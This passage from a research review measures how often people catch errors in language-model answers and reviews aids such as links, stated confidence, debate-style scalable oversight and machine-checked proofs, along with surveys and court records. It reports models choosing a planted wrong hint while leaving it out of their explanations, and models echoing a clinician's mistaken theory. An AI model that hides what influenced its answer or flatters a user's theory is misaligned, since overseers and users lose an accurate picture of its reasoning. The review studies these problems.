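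Part of the gap reflects chance differences between the groups. When students in the model group first attempted each case without the model, their confidence averaged 5.2 out of 10, and the paper's index of overconfidence (average confidence minus accuracy) was 0.06. This implies that they were already right about 46% of the time, so the model raised their accuracy by about 31 points rather than 45.

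That is still a large gain, and members of the public in the British trial had nothing comparable. One reason is that the students didn't have to describe the case themselves. They pasted in the full text with a prepared prompt, and had to do it again if anything was missing. The prompt asked for five diagnoses, each with a likelihood and a brief explanation. GPT-4o's first suggestion was right 71.6% of the time, so a student who knew no medicine could have matched that score by copying it.

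The remaining six points depended on finding errors. Across the 34 students and three cases, the model's first suggestion was right 73 times and wrong 29 times. The students turned 8 right suggestions into wrong diagnoses. Since they finished with 79 correct diagnoses, they must have corrected 14 of the model's errors:

73 − 8 + 14 = 79.

This gives a detection rate of at least 48% (14 of 29) and a false rejection rate of 11% (8 of 73).

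Nearly all the model's errors concerned one patient, a 20-year-old woman with rheumatoid arthritis. Before consulting the model, 25 of the 34 students had diagnosed her correctly. GPT-4o usually suggested juvenile idiopathic arthritis, a disease that by definition begins in childhood. Afterwards 13 students chose that diagnosis, up from one, and only 18 were still right. Two students who had been right asked the model about the age limit for the juvenile disease, which a layperson probably would not have known to do, and kept their own diagnosis.

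The model helped much more with a rarer disease, granulomatosis with polyangiitis, which inflames the blood vessels. No student in the control group diagnosed it correctly, while 85% of those with the model did.

The trial can't fully separate the effect of the students' knowledge from the effect of how the model received the case. That would take a group of laypeople who pasted in the full text, or students who described the case in their own words. In the German trial, laypeople read ChatGPT's answer to a patient's full description and their decisions didn't improve, which suggests that a full description isn't enough. But those participants had to judge how urgently the patient needed care, and models have been weaker at that than at diagnosis.

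### Specialists checking work in their own field

A fully qualified person can still miss many errors. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) tested this on the long research reports that AI agents compile from many sources. The study recruited doctoral researchers in fields such as public health and control theory who had each published a peer-reviewed paper in the area as first author. These participants wrote their own questions, had AI systems produce the reports, and chose the three reports they felt most confident about checking.

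The reports contained 143 hidden test claims. Huang and colleagues had altered 120 of them to introduce an error, such as a reversed cause and effect, a missing qualification or a citation to the wrong source. The specialists knew there were hidden tests and that they had to pass them for full pay.

The specialists judged 60.8% of the test claims correctly. Calling every claim unsupported would have scored 84%, because that share of the claims was false. The specialists caught between 53% and 73% of the planted errors, depending on how their mistakes were divided between true and false claims. The task was unusually hard, since checking a single claim could take hours.

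The specialists then saw an AI fact-checker's verdicts and reasons and could revise their own verdicts. The first fact-checker was wrong about 39 of the 143 claims. The specialists rejected 19 of its wrong verdicts and 8 of its 104 right ones, which gives a detection rate of 49% and a false rejection rate of 8%. They kept their own verdict in 19 of the 23 cases where they had initially been right and the fact-checker was wrong. When both were wrong, the specialists never corrected the mistake, probably because the procedure asked them to review only disagreements. After two more rounds with better fact-checkers, the specialists' accuracy reached 90.9%.

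In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) planted errors in an AI system's assessments of teaching videos by changing some of its scores by at least two points on a five-point scale. Twelve people with degrees and teaching experience first scored 12 videos on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. They then saw the AI's scores and reasons, and rated how far they agreed with each one. The researchers told them that the AI could be wrong but not that some errors were planted.

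The raters tended to agree less with the planted scores than with the correct ones. The AUC (area under the curve) was 0.77, which means a randomly chosen planted score had a 77% chance of getting a lower agreement rating than a randomly chosen correct score, counting ties as half. Guessing would give 50%. If a rating of 1 or 2 out of 5 counts as a rejection, the raters rejected 44% of the planted scores and 10% of the correct ones. They rejected 29% of the planted scores that were two points off and 55% of those that were four points off.

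The raters seldom changed their own scores, revising 21% of them after seeing a planted error and 17% after seeing a correct score. They had scored the videos independently beforehand, so keeping their own score was often the right response to a planted error. Only about 11 of the 312 ratings moved towards the planted score. A person who asks a chatbot a question without first forming her own view has no earlier judgment to keep.

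Dong and colleagues also removed planted errors that required knowledge from outside the video, which made the task easier. One video contained a real mistake of this kind. It placed DNA replication in the first stage of meiosis, the cell division that produces eggs and sperm, but replication happens before meiosis begins. The AI system caught the mistake, but all 12 raters accepted the explanation at first, and one commented that they didn't know enough to judge it.

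In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues, 2026), ten scientists and engineers from NASA's Langley Research Center judged a model's answers to questions about papers they had written, which made them highly qualified to find errors. All ten noticed that the model had misinterpreted a paper, but only one set out to check the citations. Another noticed a false citation because it got the expert's own name wrong.

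The scientists then rechecked the answers with a checklist of 34 questions, and more of them found fabricated citation details. (The paper's table counts eight people, while its text names five.) Looking up a reference takes no knowledge of aeroacoustics, so many of these experts missed errors that a careful layperson could have found. Current models probably fabricate fewer citations than Mixtral, the small 2023 model used in the study. The study doesn't give a detection rate because nobody counted the errors that the scientists missed both times.

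The table compares the studies that allow an estimate. The last column is calculated for a source that is right 90% of the time, so the figure for a user who accepted every answer would be 10%.

| People and task | Detection rate | False rejection rate | Wrong share of accepted answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laypeople, GPT-3's medical answers | 13% | 5% | 9.2% |
| Laypeople, reasoning puzzles | 20% | 7% | 8.7% |
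| Inexperienced radiologists, mammograms | at least 20% | 20% | up to 10.1% |
| Very experienced radiologists, mammograms | at least 46% | 18% | up to 6.9% |
| Medical students, rheumatology | at least 48% | 11% | up to 6.1% |
| People with teaching experience, video scores | 44% | 10% | 6.5% |
| Doctoral researchers, verdicts on claims in their field | 49% | 8% | 5.8% |

Only the two groups of radiologists faced the same errors, so they provide the best evidence that experience itself makes a difference. The other tasks differed in difficulty and in what counted as a rejection. Four groups have detection rates between 44% and 49%, which is probably partly a coincidence.

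### Doctors who use a model

Trials with practising doctors compare their decisions with and without a model, so the results also reflect how often doctors ignore good advice. In 2024 Goh and colleagues gave 50 doctors an hour to work on up to six written cases. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the median score for diagnostic reasoning was 76% for doctors with a language model and 74% for those without, not a significant difference. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it, so the doctors who had it could have gained much more by following it.

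Doctors who had a model did better in later trials. Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026) summarise two of these trials in *AI Consilium*. In 2025 Goh and colleagues found that doctors with GPT-4 made better decisions about patient care than doctors without it, but took longer. In 2026 Everett and colleagues tested the AI as a first opinion and as a second opinion, and both arrangements improved diagnosis compared with conventional resources. But neither trial showed that a doctor with a model did better than the model alone.

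A simple calculation shows why this is difficult. Let a be the model's accuracy, f the share of its right answers that the doctor rejects, and c the share of its wrong answers that she replaces with the right one. If rejecting a right answer always leads to a wrong decision, she improves on the model only when

(1 − a)c > af, or c > f × a/(1 − a).

If a model is right 90% of the time, a doctor improves on its answers only when the share of its errors she corrects is more than nine times the share of its right answers she rejects. If she rejects 8% of the right answers, she has to correct more than 72% of the errors. The rheumatology students' model was right only 71.6% of the time, so they needed to correct more than about 28% of its errors, and they corrected 48%. As models improve, a doctor with the same skill at checking becomes less likely to improve on their answers, although she may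 still catch an error that would have harmed a patient.

Wrong advice can also make doctors do worse than they would on their own. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation despite evidence against it. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which correct AI advice helped greatly, but wrong advice made them less accurate than they were unaided. Bokov and colleagues describe a 2023 trial by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations didn't remove the effect.

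*The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* reports that physicians have shown the same bias with a language model. It also distinguishes following wrong advice from failing to act because the AI didn't mention something. The second error is harder to study by planting wrong statements, because the doctor has no statement to reject.

Expertise also affects the answer a doctor receives. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, tested this without real doctors, using 61 published cases and 21 configurations of eight models. They gave the models each case alone, then with notes from a simulated clinician.

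When an expert's notes included the right diagnosis, the models listed it 20.4 percentage points more often on average, probably in part because they were repeating the notes. When the notes left out the right diagnosis, as an inexperienced clinician's might, the models listed it 5.4 points less often on average. The drop was 29.8 points for GPT-4o, while Gemini 3 Pro barely changed.

A doctor who tells a model her theory and then hears the same theory from it has therefore learned less than she may think. By Goldman's formula, the model's agreement is weak evidence if it would probably have agreed with a wrong theory too. Afolabi and colleagues found that models' explanations can also omit this influence. When a medical exam question included a hint that a particular wrong option was correct, the three models they tested chose that option 74% to 85% of the time. ChatGPT and Gemini almost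 never mentioned the hint in their explanations.

### Education, experience with AI and confidence

The evidence that general education helps people find errors is mostly indirect and not encouraging. The laypeople in Afolabi and colleagues' study were all at university or had degrees, but their trust was a weak guide to accuracy for two of the three models. On GPQA, highly educated people from other fields scored only 34% even with web access. These results show that education doesn't replace knowledge of the subject, but not whether it helps at all, because neither study compared people with more and less schooling.

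Having used AI before doesn't seem to help people find errors either. All 34 students in the rheumatology trial's model group had used language models, and 13 still chose juvenile arthritis for the 20-year-old. Seven of the ten NASA participants used language models for scholarly or general purposes. Several compared the system with commercial chatbots they knew, but most of them still didn't check the citations.

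Teaching people where a particular model fails may be more useful. In *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) described to users kinds of questions that a model often got wrong. Users became better at anticipating the model's errors, but they and the model together were no more accurate. A user who knows that an answer is likely to be wrong still has to find the right one. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites work suggesting that a model may help doctors more when they also receive training in AI.

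People who know AI well might also overestimate how well they do with it. None of these experiments tests that, because none compares users' estimates of their own results across levels of AI experience. In the rheumatology trial, using a model raised the students' average confidence from 5.2 to 7.0 out of 10. Their accuracy rose even more, so as a group they were slightly underconfident.

But the students' confidence became less useful for deciding which diagnoses to check again. Before they used the model, students who were more confident in a diagnosis were more likely to be right. Afterwards, there was no detectable relationship between confidence and accuracy. Huang and colleagues' specialists also reported high confidence in their unaided verdicts on the test claims, even though about four in ten were wrong.

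### Experts who ask about another field

Most experts who consult a general-purpose model will eventually ask about a subject outside their own. Mars argues that neighbouring fields are especially risky, because a problem may look familiar but have different causes. The expert recognises the vocabulary and applies an explanation from her own field without doubting it. Thinking harder may not help, since she reasons with the same assumptions. Mars predicts that experts will do worse on such problems than novices, who know that the subject is unfamiliar and are more cautious.

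Huang and colleagues saw a milder version of this in a pilot for *DeepFact*. Researchers who specialised in training language models by trial and error were often slower and less accurate when they checked a report about models that look up documents, even though both subjects belong to language-model research. People who had changed topics had trouble with recent work in their old one. Professors often missed details that doctoral students caught, despite having broader knowledge. The pilot supports the idea that checking an answer can require very narrow knowledge, but it reports no error rates. It also had no novices, so it doesn't test Mars's stronger prediction.

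The effect of related training probably depends on the question. A dermatologist with the same symptoms as the woman with the sore jaw would probably mention her eye and so get a better answer. But if the dermatologist asked about treatment in a speciality she last studied twenty years ago, she might understand every word of the reply without knowing that the guidelines had changed.

An expert outside her field may also put a mistaken theory into the question, and the model may build on it. Lopez and colleagues tested a partial remedy on GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. When the prompt made clear that the clinician was unsure, the models regained accuracy they had lost to misleading notes and still benefited from good ones.

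## Trials of aids to checking: sources, stated confidence, second opinions and machine-checked proof

Few people can get professional training before asking a question, so researchers have tested aids that might help untrained readers find errors. A good aid raises the detection rate by more than it raises the false rejection rate. In trials, links to sources have helped a little, and most other aids have helped less. Machine-checked proof works far better, but hardly any question that people take to a doctor or lawyer has an answer that can be proved this way.

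### Sources and explanations

Links should help users check an answer because they lead to text the model didn't write, and explanations should help because the reasons given for a wrong answer may be visibly bad. Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested both with 308 American adults in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. Each person answered eight two-choice factual questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, and saw a response to each from an invented chatbot called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. Some responses included a paragraph of explanation, some three links, some both and some neither.

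Anyone who disagreed with Theta had to choose the other answer, so the two rates follow from the results. The last column applies them to a chatbot that is right 90% of the time.

| Response included | Detection rate | False rejection rate | Right final answers with a 90% chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 21.8% | 32.8% | 63% |
| Explanation | 17.2% | 21.8% | 72% |
| Links | 31.8% | 26.6% | 69% |
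| Explanation and links | 23.1% | 20.1% | 74% |

Explanations made people agree with Theta more often whether it was right or wrong. Links on their own made people agree more often when it was right and less often when it was wrong, and their effect differed significantly between the two cases. Without links, participants rejected right answers more often than wrong ones, probably because the researchers chose questions that fewer than half of a pilot group had got right, so the wrong answer tended to look more plausible. The differences between the rows are therefore more informative than the rates themselves.

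Readers given only links caught the most errors, but they would be more accurate overall than readers given links and an explanation only if the chatbot were right less than about 57% of the time. Above that rate, the right answers that readers accept because of the explanation outnumber the errors they miss because of it. Someone who copied every answer from the chatbot that was right 90% of the time would do better than any of these readers.

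The links might have helped more if more people had opened them, but 189 of the 308 participants never did. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link got the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had links but didn't open them. Careful people may be more likely to click, so we can't attribute the whole difference to the links. Kim and colleagues found that all of the links were real and relevant, but they cite other research in which AI search engines often produced statements that their sources didn't support.

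Links also made people more confident in their final answers, even when Theta was wrong (5.4 out of 7, compared with 4.9 for a bare answer). An earlier paper, *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), found something similar when people checked claims using retrieved passages, a model's explanations or both. Their average confidence in wrong judgments was above 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, and it was higher with passages than with explanations alone.

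Three of Theta's twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but its population figures, about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, put the share at roughly half. Participants rejected 30% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations, compared with 17% of those with consistent ones, so they still accepted most of the answers whose explanations were contradictory.

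The contradictions arose by chance on only three questions, so the comparison may partly reflect those questions rather than the contradictions themselves. None of the right answers contained a contradiction, so the experiment can't show how often people would reject a right answer because of one. Kim and colleagues suggest that software could highlight contradictions for readers. That seems worth trying, although it wouldn't help with wrong answers that are consistent.

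### Searching the web

Most people who check a chatbot's answer probably use a search engine, which should help in the same way as a link but doesn't rely on the chatbot's choice of sources. Huang and Hong (2025), in *Exploring User Behavior and Validation Proficiency in Assessing Responses*, asked 15 people from their university to judge ChatGPT's answers to 30 yes-or-no questions about Alzheimer's disease, 28 of which ChatGPT had answered correctly. Participants judged the answers first from their own knowledge, then again with ten Google results beside each.

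After seeing the search results, participants rejected fewer correct answers (23%, down from 30%) but also fewer wrong ones (27%, down from 50%). The share of accepted answers that were wrong rose from 4.9% to 6.4%, close to the 6.7% that would result from accepting everything. Huang and Hong counted "I'm not sure" as a rejection. Only three of the 15 initial rejections of wrong answers were outright, so the other 12 must have been "I'm not sure" responses. Many of these unsure participants seem to have believed the wrong answers after seeing the search results. For example, ChatGPT said that tremor is common in Alzheimer's disease, and the results mentioned tremor in connection with Parkinson's disease without explaining the difference.

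This is weak evidence, because there were only two wrong answers and the fall in detection narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.052). The paper also states that participants identified about 70% of the wrong answers, but in its results, 70% is the share of *right* answers they accepted before searching. People who opened more links did reject more of the wrong answers.

A much larger study, *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, May 2026), examined when people decide to check. Its 199 participants got six multiple-choice questions and a chatbot that was right on half of them. They could search the web or use any other tool, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

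Errors by the chatbot had no detectable effect on whether people checked its answers. Checking was mostly a personal habit, as 82 people visited ordinary web pages for all six questions and 63 never visited any. People who trusted chatbots were less likely to look elsewhere. The number of web pages people visited didn't predict their accuracy.

The questions were unusually hard to settle by searching, because the researchers had looked for topics on which online sources conflict. One question was which non-primate animals first recognised themselves in a mirror. Bottlenose dolphins did so in a 2001 study, but a 2006 study of Asian elephants became more famous, and many websites name elephants instead. Search would probably work better for a question about train fares. Having to install tracking software also put many people off, so those who stayed may not be typical.

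People who thought a question was too difficult for the chatbot rejected more of its wrong answers but also more of its right ones, and were slightly less accurate overall. People familiar with terms such as "token" and "hallucination" tended to do better when the chatbot was wrong, and not significantly worse when it was right. Participants agreed with wrong answers more often when the chatbot used emojis and warm phrases, though few mentioned its manner when they explained their decisions.

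### Stated confidence

Readers could focus their checking on doubtful answers if the model flagged them. The probabilities a model assigns to the options when it picks an answer are a fairly good guide to when it is right. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024; a preprint later published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*) tested whether this information reaches readers. Participants read a model's answer with its explanation and estimated the probability that the answer was right. The study compared these estimates with the model's own probabilities, which participants never saw.

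They measured two gaps. The first concerns calibration. The researchers sorted answers into groups by confidence and calculated

calibration error = sum over groups of (share of answers in the group) × |average confidence − accuracy|.

Suppose a reader judges half of the answers 90% likely to be right and the other half 60% likely, and 60% of each half are right. Her calibration error is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.15. In the experiments, readers had larger calibration errors than the models did, and on multiple-choice questions this was mainly because readers overestimated the models' accuracy.

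The second gap is in telling right answers from wrong ones. For a randomly chosen pair of one right and one wrong answer, the model's own confidence was higher for the right one about 75% to 78% of the time. Readers' confidence was higher for the right one only 59% to 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The explanations therefore left out most of the information about likely errors contained in the models' probabilities.

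In further experiments, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of the explanations, from a bare statement of about nine words to explanations with a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model. Readers were more confident in answers with longer explanations but no better at telling which answers were right.

The researchers also had the models open their responses with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and readers adjusted their confidence accordingly. When the researchers kept only the responses whose wording matched the model's actual probability, both gaps narrowed. This was a calculation on existing data, so the study doesn't show that the method works in live use. The models were also old, and the questions were hard enough that the models got only about half to two thirds right.

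Better-matched wording did not improve participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions. They could tell that an answer was doubtful without knowing which of the other three options was right. When they overrode the model, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of those questions.

That matters less to a person who can call a pharmacist, because she only needs to know when to call. But the wording would have to be reliable, and the chatbots in the psychiatric triage test sounded confident even about the emergencies they missed.

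### Second opinions from a model

A reader who can't judge a model's answer might get help from that model or another one. AI developers need similar help because they train models partly on people's ratings of answers, and those ratings become less reliable as models come to know more than the raters. *Scalable oversight* is research on how people could still supervise such models. For example, two models might argue opposite sides before a human judge, who is in much the same position as a tenant asking a model about her lease.

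*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with difficult questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, a constructed language very few people know. Each question had two possible answers, and the model answered 75% of the questions correctly. Participants knew only that the model was correct most of the time.

In the first experiment, 192 people answered four questions each, discussed them with GPT-3.5, and answered again. Their accuracy rose from about 55% to 71%. Copying the model's direct answers would have raised it to 75%.

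Half of these participants had first read two arguments by the model, one for each answer, similar to the debate that Goldman's novice watches. They did better than the others when the model was wrong, and the researchers found no matching loss when it was right. The overall difference was small (73% compared with 69%) and not statistically significant, and the separate analysis of the model's errors was exploratory. This is still the most promising result for this kind of aid, and anyone can try the method by asking a chatbot to argue both sides.

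Questioning the model sometimes worked too. In 72 cases, the participant was right although the model's direct answer was wrong. In 40 of these, the participant had drawn contradictory statements from the model, pieced the answer together from its replies, or both. In another 20, the model had given the right answer during the conversation. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions would fail against a model whose wrong answers are consistent with one another.

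The second experiment gave people much more time. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each judged 48 answers from GPT-4, spending about 20 minutes researching each one online. Half the freelancers also received a list of points to research, which GPT-4 had written to help them test its answer. Final accuracy was 73% with the list and 74% without, so neither group did better than if it had simply copied GPT-4's answers. The list didn't help people resist wrong answers, and it made them slower to accept right ones. Experts thought only about 40% of the suggested points were likely to help.

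After their research, participants became more confident in the model's answer, even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports existing beliefs. A wrong answer usually contains many true statements, and a reader who confirms a few of them may feel she has confirmed the conclusion.

Some of the freelancers could earn a $15 bonus for each right answer, and they showed the same pattern. Shaw and Nave couldn't tell whether payment or feedback had helped the people solving their puzzles. The freelancers' results make it a little more likely that it was feedback, though the tasks were very different.

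Recchia and colleagues also had ten people research the questions without seeing any AI answer. They averaged 73%, about the same as the 106 people who had seen the model's answers. Two of the ten did better than all 106, and two did worse than nearly all of them. Ten people are too few for a firm conclusion, but users who have time might benefit from looking up a question before reading the chatbot's reply.

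These results are less encouraging than those of a 2022 study by Bowman and colleagues, in which people working with a model did better than either the model or people alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed its data and found that longer conversations were associated with worse results on questions of factual knowledge. They suspect that participants relied on their own knowledge when they had it and otherwise deferred to the model. This strategy is sensible, but it helps less as models come to know more, and it hardly helps a lay user who knows nothing about the subject.

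### Errors that two models share

Asking a different model helps little if the two tend to make the same mistakes, as Goldman's formula implies.

Ryan, Davoren and Elwyn (2026), in *Fact-Checking Large Language Model Responses to a Health Care Prompt*, compared two models with three pharmacists. The imagined patient is a 23-year-old woman who takes isotretinoin, an acne drug that can cause severe birth defects, and thinks she may be pregnant. At first she mentions only "acne capsules". When the researchers asked the models what else a medical expert would want to know, GPT-4o asked about the medication, but OpenBioLLM-70B, a model specialised in biomedicine, did not.

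The patient then named the drug, and both models checked the answer GPT-4o gave her. The pharmacists divided that answer into 16 claims and rated 13 true and three mostly true. Each model found 13 claims and rated all of them true, which the paper counts as 86% agreement with the experts.

The disagreements concerned the most important advice. The answer understated the importance of folic acid. It also gave conflicting advice, to stop isotretinoin after a positive pregnancy test and to stop it immediately. The pharmacists said she should stop immediately, without waiting for a test. The researchers had also asked for a separate check for contradictions, which missed this one. A patient who ran both checks would have seen no errors reported and might have kept taking the drug.

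The models did far better on 20 separate statements about medicines, half of them false. Both rejected all ten false statements, and the only mistake was that OpenBioLLM-70B also rejected a true one about an antihistamine for infants. But the false statements were plainly false, such as that the migraine drug sumatriptan treats dizziness and drowsiness. The faults in the answer about isotretinoin were a contradiction and a lack of urgency, which a check of one claim at a time can easily miss because no sentence was false by itself.

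One scenario can't show how often models make the same errors, and both models date from 2024. Newer models may well catch the contradiction, but the errors of better models aren't necessarily more independent of each other. If the user makes the same error too, it may go unnoticed, as in the *DeepFact* study.

Yazan and colleagues offer some evidence for asking another AI, since people who tended to consult other AI tools were more accurate overall. But consulting them more than usual on a particular question made no difference, so the higher accuracy may come from the kind of person who consults other tools. The researchers also chose which wrong answer their chatbot gave, and another chatbot would not always have repeated it.

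### Answers that need little trust

Some answers can be checked without judging whoever produced them. By July 2026, the AI model Fable had helped to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing claim in algebra about maps built from polynomials. The conjecture was that if a certain determinant, calculated from such a map's derivatives, is a constant other than zero, then another polynomial map reverses it. A single map that meets this condition but sends two different points to the same place would refute the conjecture, because it can't be reversed. A student with algebra software can check such a counterexample by calculating the determinant and substituting the two points. The mathematician Terence Tao, in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), notes that the example is extremely quick to verify, although brute force would have been very unlikely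 to find it.

OpenAI's October 2026 refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis is harder to check. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions, each involving three variables. It says that, with *n* variables, the worst cases take time that grows at least as fast as 2^(cn) for some fixed *c* above zero. Refuting it requires a proof that, for every *c* above zero, some algorithm runs faster than this on every possible list, which no number of test runs could establish. Lance Fortnow reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that OpenAI's proof came with a machine-checked version in Lean. Researchers also posted simpler proofs within days.

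Lean's core is a fairly small program that tests each step of a proof against fixed rules of logic. It rejects an invalid step however persuasive the surrounding prose is, so it catches close to 100% of such errors. It also rejects sound arguments that leave a gap, but the author can fill the gap and resubmit. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* points out that anyone can run the check on another OpenAI result, about the equations that describe moving fluids, so nobody has to take the company's word for the mathematics.

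A layperson still has to trust someone about what the computer has checked. Lean confirms that a formal statement follows from its assumptions, but not that the statement matches the headline claim. If a formal definition of running time left out some of an algorithm's steps, Lean could certify a slow algorithm as fast. The formal statement and its definitions are still much less to check than a whole proof. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, a company blog post about another release, points out that a reader has twelve formal statements to compare with the claims, instead of 249 pages. But only someone who can read both Lean and the mathematics can make that comparison.

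The assumptions behind a machine-checked proof also need checking. Mintpath's *p-neq-np-lean* offers a "machine-verified proof" that P ≠ NP. Its description says the proof assumes two statements as axioms and calls both classical results. At best, Lean has checked that the conclusion follows if those axioms are true as written, and whether P equals NP remains a famous open question in computer science.

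Lean at least forces an author to state such assumptions. Allender and Williams (2025), in *Comment on "SAT Requires Exhaustive Search"*, argue that a journal article that also claimed to prove P ≠ NP relies on an unwarranted assumption about all possible algorithms for the problem it studies.

Developers can also announce more than their proofs show. OpenAI first described its result on fluids to reporters on a press call, without publishing a proof, The Next Web reported at the time. The result it later published was narrower than the announcement had suggested. In February 2026, OpenAI said that a model had produced a "formal proof" of a formula in theoretical physics. Huschenbeth (2026), in *OpenAI Result in Theoretical Physics*, a post on a forum for Lean users, asked what kind of proof it was and in what language, because OpenAI didn't explain this in the announcement.

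Most medical and legal advice has no equivalent of Lean, partly because the facts are incomplete. A proof also needs exact definitions, but a lease may say only "reasonable notice", and whether notice was reasonable depends on how a court would weigh the facts. Whether to start a treatment depends on probabilities and on what the patient wants.

Even a perfect checker could only test whether the advice follows from what the user has said, so it could have certified every sentence of the reply to the woman with the sore jaw.

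Software can check some parts of such advice, including whether a cited case exists, whether a dose is below the published maximum and whether the arithmetic in a tax return is right. These checks are useful because they don't depend on trusting the model or on the user's training. Someone still has to decide whether the case applies to a particular lease, or whether a particular patient should take the drug at all.

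## Surveys, court records and reported harm from everyday use

Most trials give people questions that researchers chose. In everyday use, people bring their own problems to general-purpose models, and nobody tracks what usually happens next. Surveys show how many people do this and what they say they did afterwards. Court decisions, medical case reports and lawsuits describe particular failures in more detail.

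### How many people ask, and why

About half of American adults now use AI chatbots, up from a third in 2024, according to Pew Research Center's *About half of U.S. adults now use AI chatbots* (2026). KFF (2026), a health policy research organisation, surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,343 American adults in late February and early March. In the past year, 32% had asked an AI tool about their physical or mental health. Search engines (68%) and health professionals (80%) were much more common sources of health information.

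Most of the people who had asked AI (65%) said that wanting a quick answer was a major reason. Fewer cited the cost of seeing a professional (19%) or the lack of a regular doctor or an appointment (18%). OpenAI's argument that chatbots help people who have no expert to ask therefore applies to a minority of users, although 38% of those under 30 cited the lack of a doctor or an appointment. Considering the information as reliable as a professional's was a major reason for 18% of users and a minor reason for another 47%.

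About 16% of all adults had used AI to help decide whether to see a doctor, the decision that the woman with the sore jaw faced. Models have generally been weaker at this decision than at diagnosis.

Estimates of use differ widely. A Harris Poll for Merck Manuals, conducted in the same week as KFF's survey, found almost twice as many users (*More than 3 in 5 Americans use AI tools for medical information*, 2026). KFF recruited people at random and interviewed some by telephone, while Harris surveyed people only online. The questions probably differed too, so neither percentage is exact. A third survey, by Gallup and the non-profit group West Health, asked about the past 30 days and found that a quarter of adults had used AI for health information (Raynes and Maese, *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits*). West Health (2026) gives the sample size.

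The best evidence on legal problems is British. *One in six people with a legal problem turning to AI* (2026), by the legal charity JUSTICE, reports that many people asked chatbots about housing, employment, debt and family disputes, which legal aid largely doesn't cover. JUSTICE ran the study with a research group called the Administrative Fairness Lab. JUSTICE's *What AI Chatbots Can Teach Us About Unmet Legal Needs* says they recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They used quotas for age, gender and ethnicity, but people who do paid surveys online may still use chatbots more than other people do.

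| Survey | People asked | Share using AI |
|---|---|---|
| Gallup and West Health | More than 5,500 US adults, October–December 2025 | 25% for health in the past 30 days |
| JUSTICE | 1,428 UK adults with a recent legal dispute, December 2025–January 2026 | 16% for help with the dispute |
| KFF | 1,343 US adults, February–March 2026 | 32% for health in the past year |
| Merck Manuals | 2,057 US adults, February–March 2026 | 62% for medical information |

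Surveys on health and on legal disputes provide little evidence about personal finance. JUSTICE's survey covers debt and consumer problems, but not decisions such as choosing a pension fund, because these aren't legal disputes.

### What people say about checking

In KFF's survey, 58% of those who had asked AI about their physical health later followed up with a doctor or other professional, as did 42% of those who had asked about their mental health. About 12% of all American adults, and 21% of those under 30, had asked about their physical health and didn't follow up.

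These figures don't show how many people checked an answer. Someone who asks a chatbot about her blood test the night before an appointment counts as having followed up with a doctor, even if she never mentions the chatbot. One "yes" also covers a year of questions, so she may have seen a doctor about the one that frightened her and acted on ten others without seeing one. People may also overstate how careful they are, because checking sounds responsible. Yazan and colleagues recorded what people did instead of asking them, and found that about a third never opened an ordinary web page.

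Raynes and Maese report that about 14 million American adults had skipped a visit to a health professional after using AI. Some probably avoided an unnecessary visit, since many questions about colds and sore knees don't need a doctor. Others may have missed treatment they needed, but the survey data can't distinguish the two groups.

Many people also think they could spot a false answer. In May 2026, KFF asked 2,480 American adults whether they could tell true from false health information from AI chatbots, and 56% were at least somewhat confident that they could. That share was 69% among people who used AI for health at least monthly and 51% among the rest. In a 2024 KFF poll, 56% were *not* confident, but that question was about information from chatbots in general. Confidence may have grown with use, but lay readers in the experiments accepted most of the bad answers. Regular users may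 be better at spotting them than those readers, but their confidence alone doesn't show that they are.

Among British people with a legal dispute, those who used a chatbot were more likely than others to seek further help from Citizens Advice or a legal charity, according to New Law Journal's *JUSTICE research finds AI chatbot chaos* (2026). This is mildly encouraging because it suggests that many people use a chatbot in addition to human advice, but it could also mean that people with harder problems seek help from more sources.

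### Invented citations in court

Court filings offer a better test than surveys because other people check them. Language models sometimes invent citations to earlier decisions, and the opponent and the judge both have good reason to look them up.

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer who teaches legal data analysis, keeps a public database of cases in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI. He had identified 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). The most recent breakdown by type of person comes from Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data. Of the 1,492 American entries it analysed on 12 October, 885 (59%) concerned people representing themselves and 587 (39%) involved lawyers.

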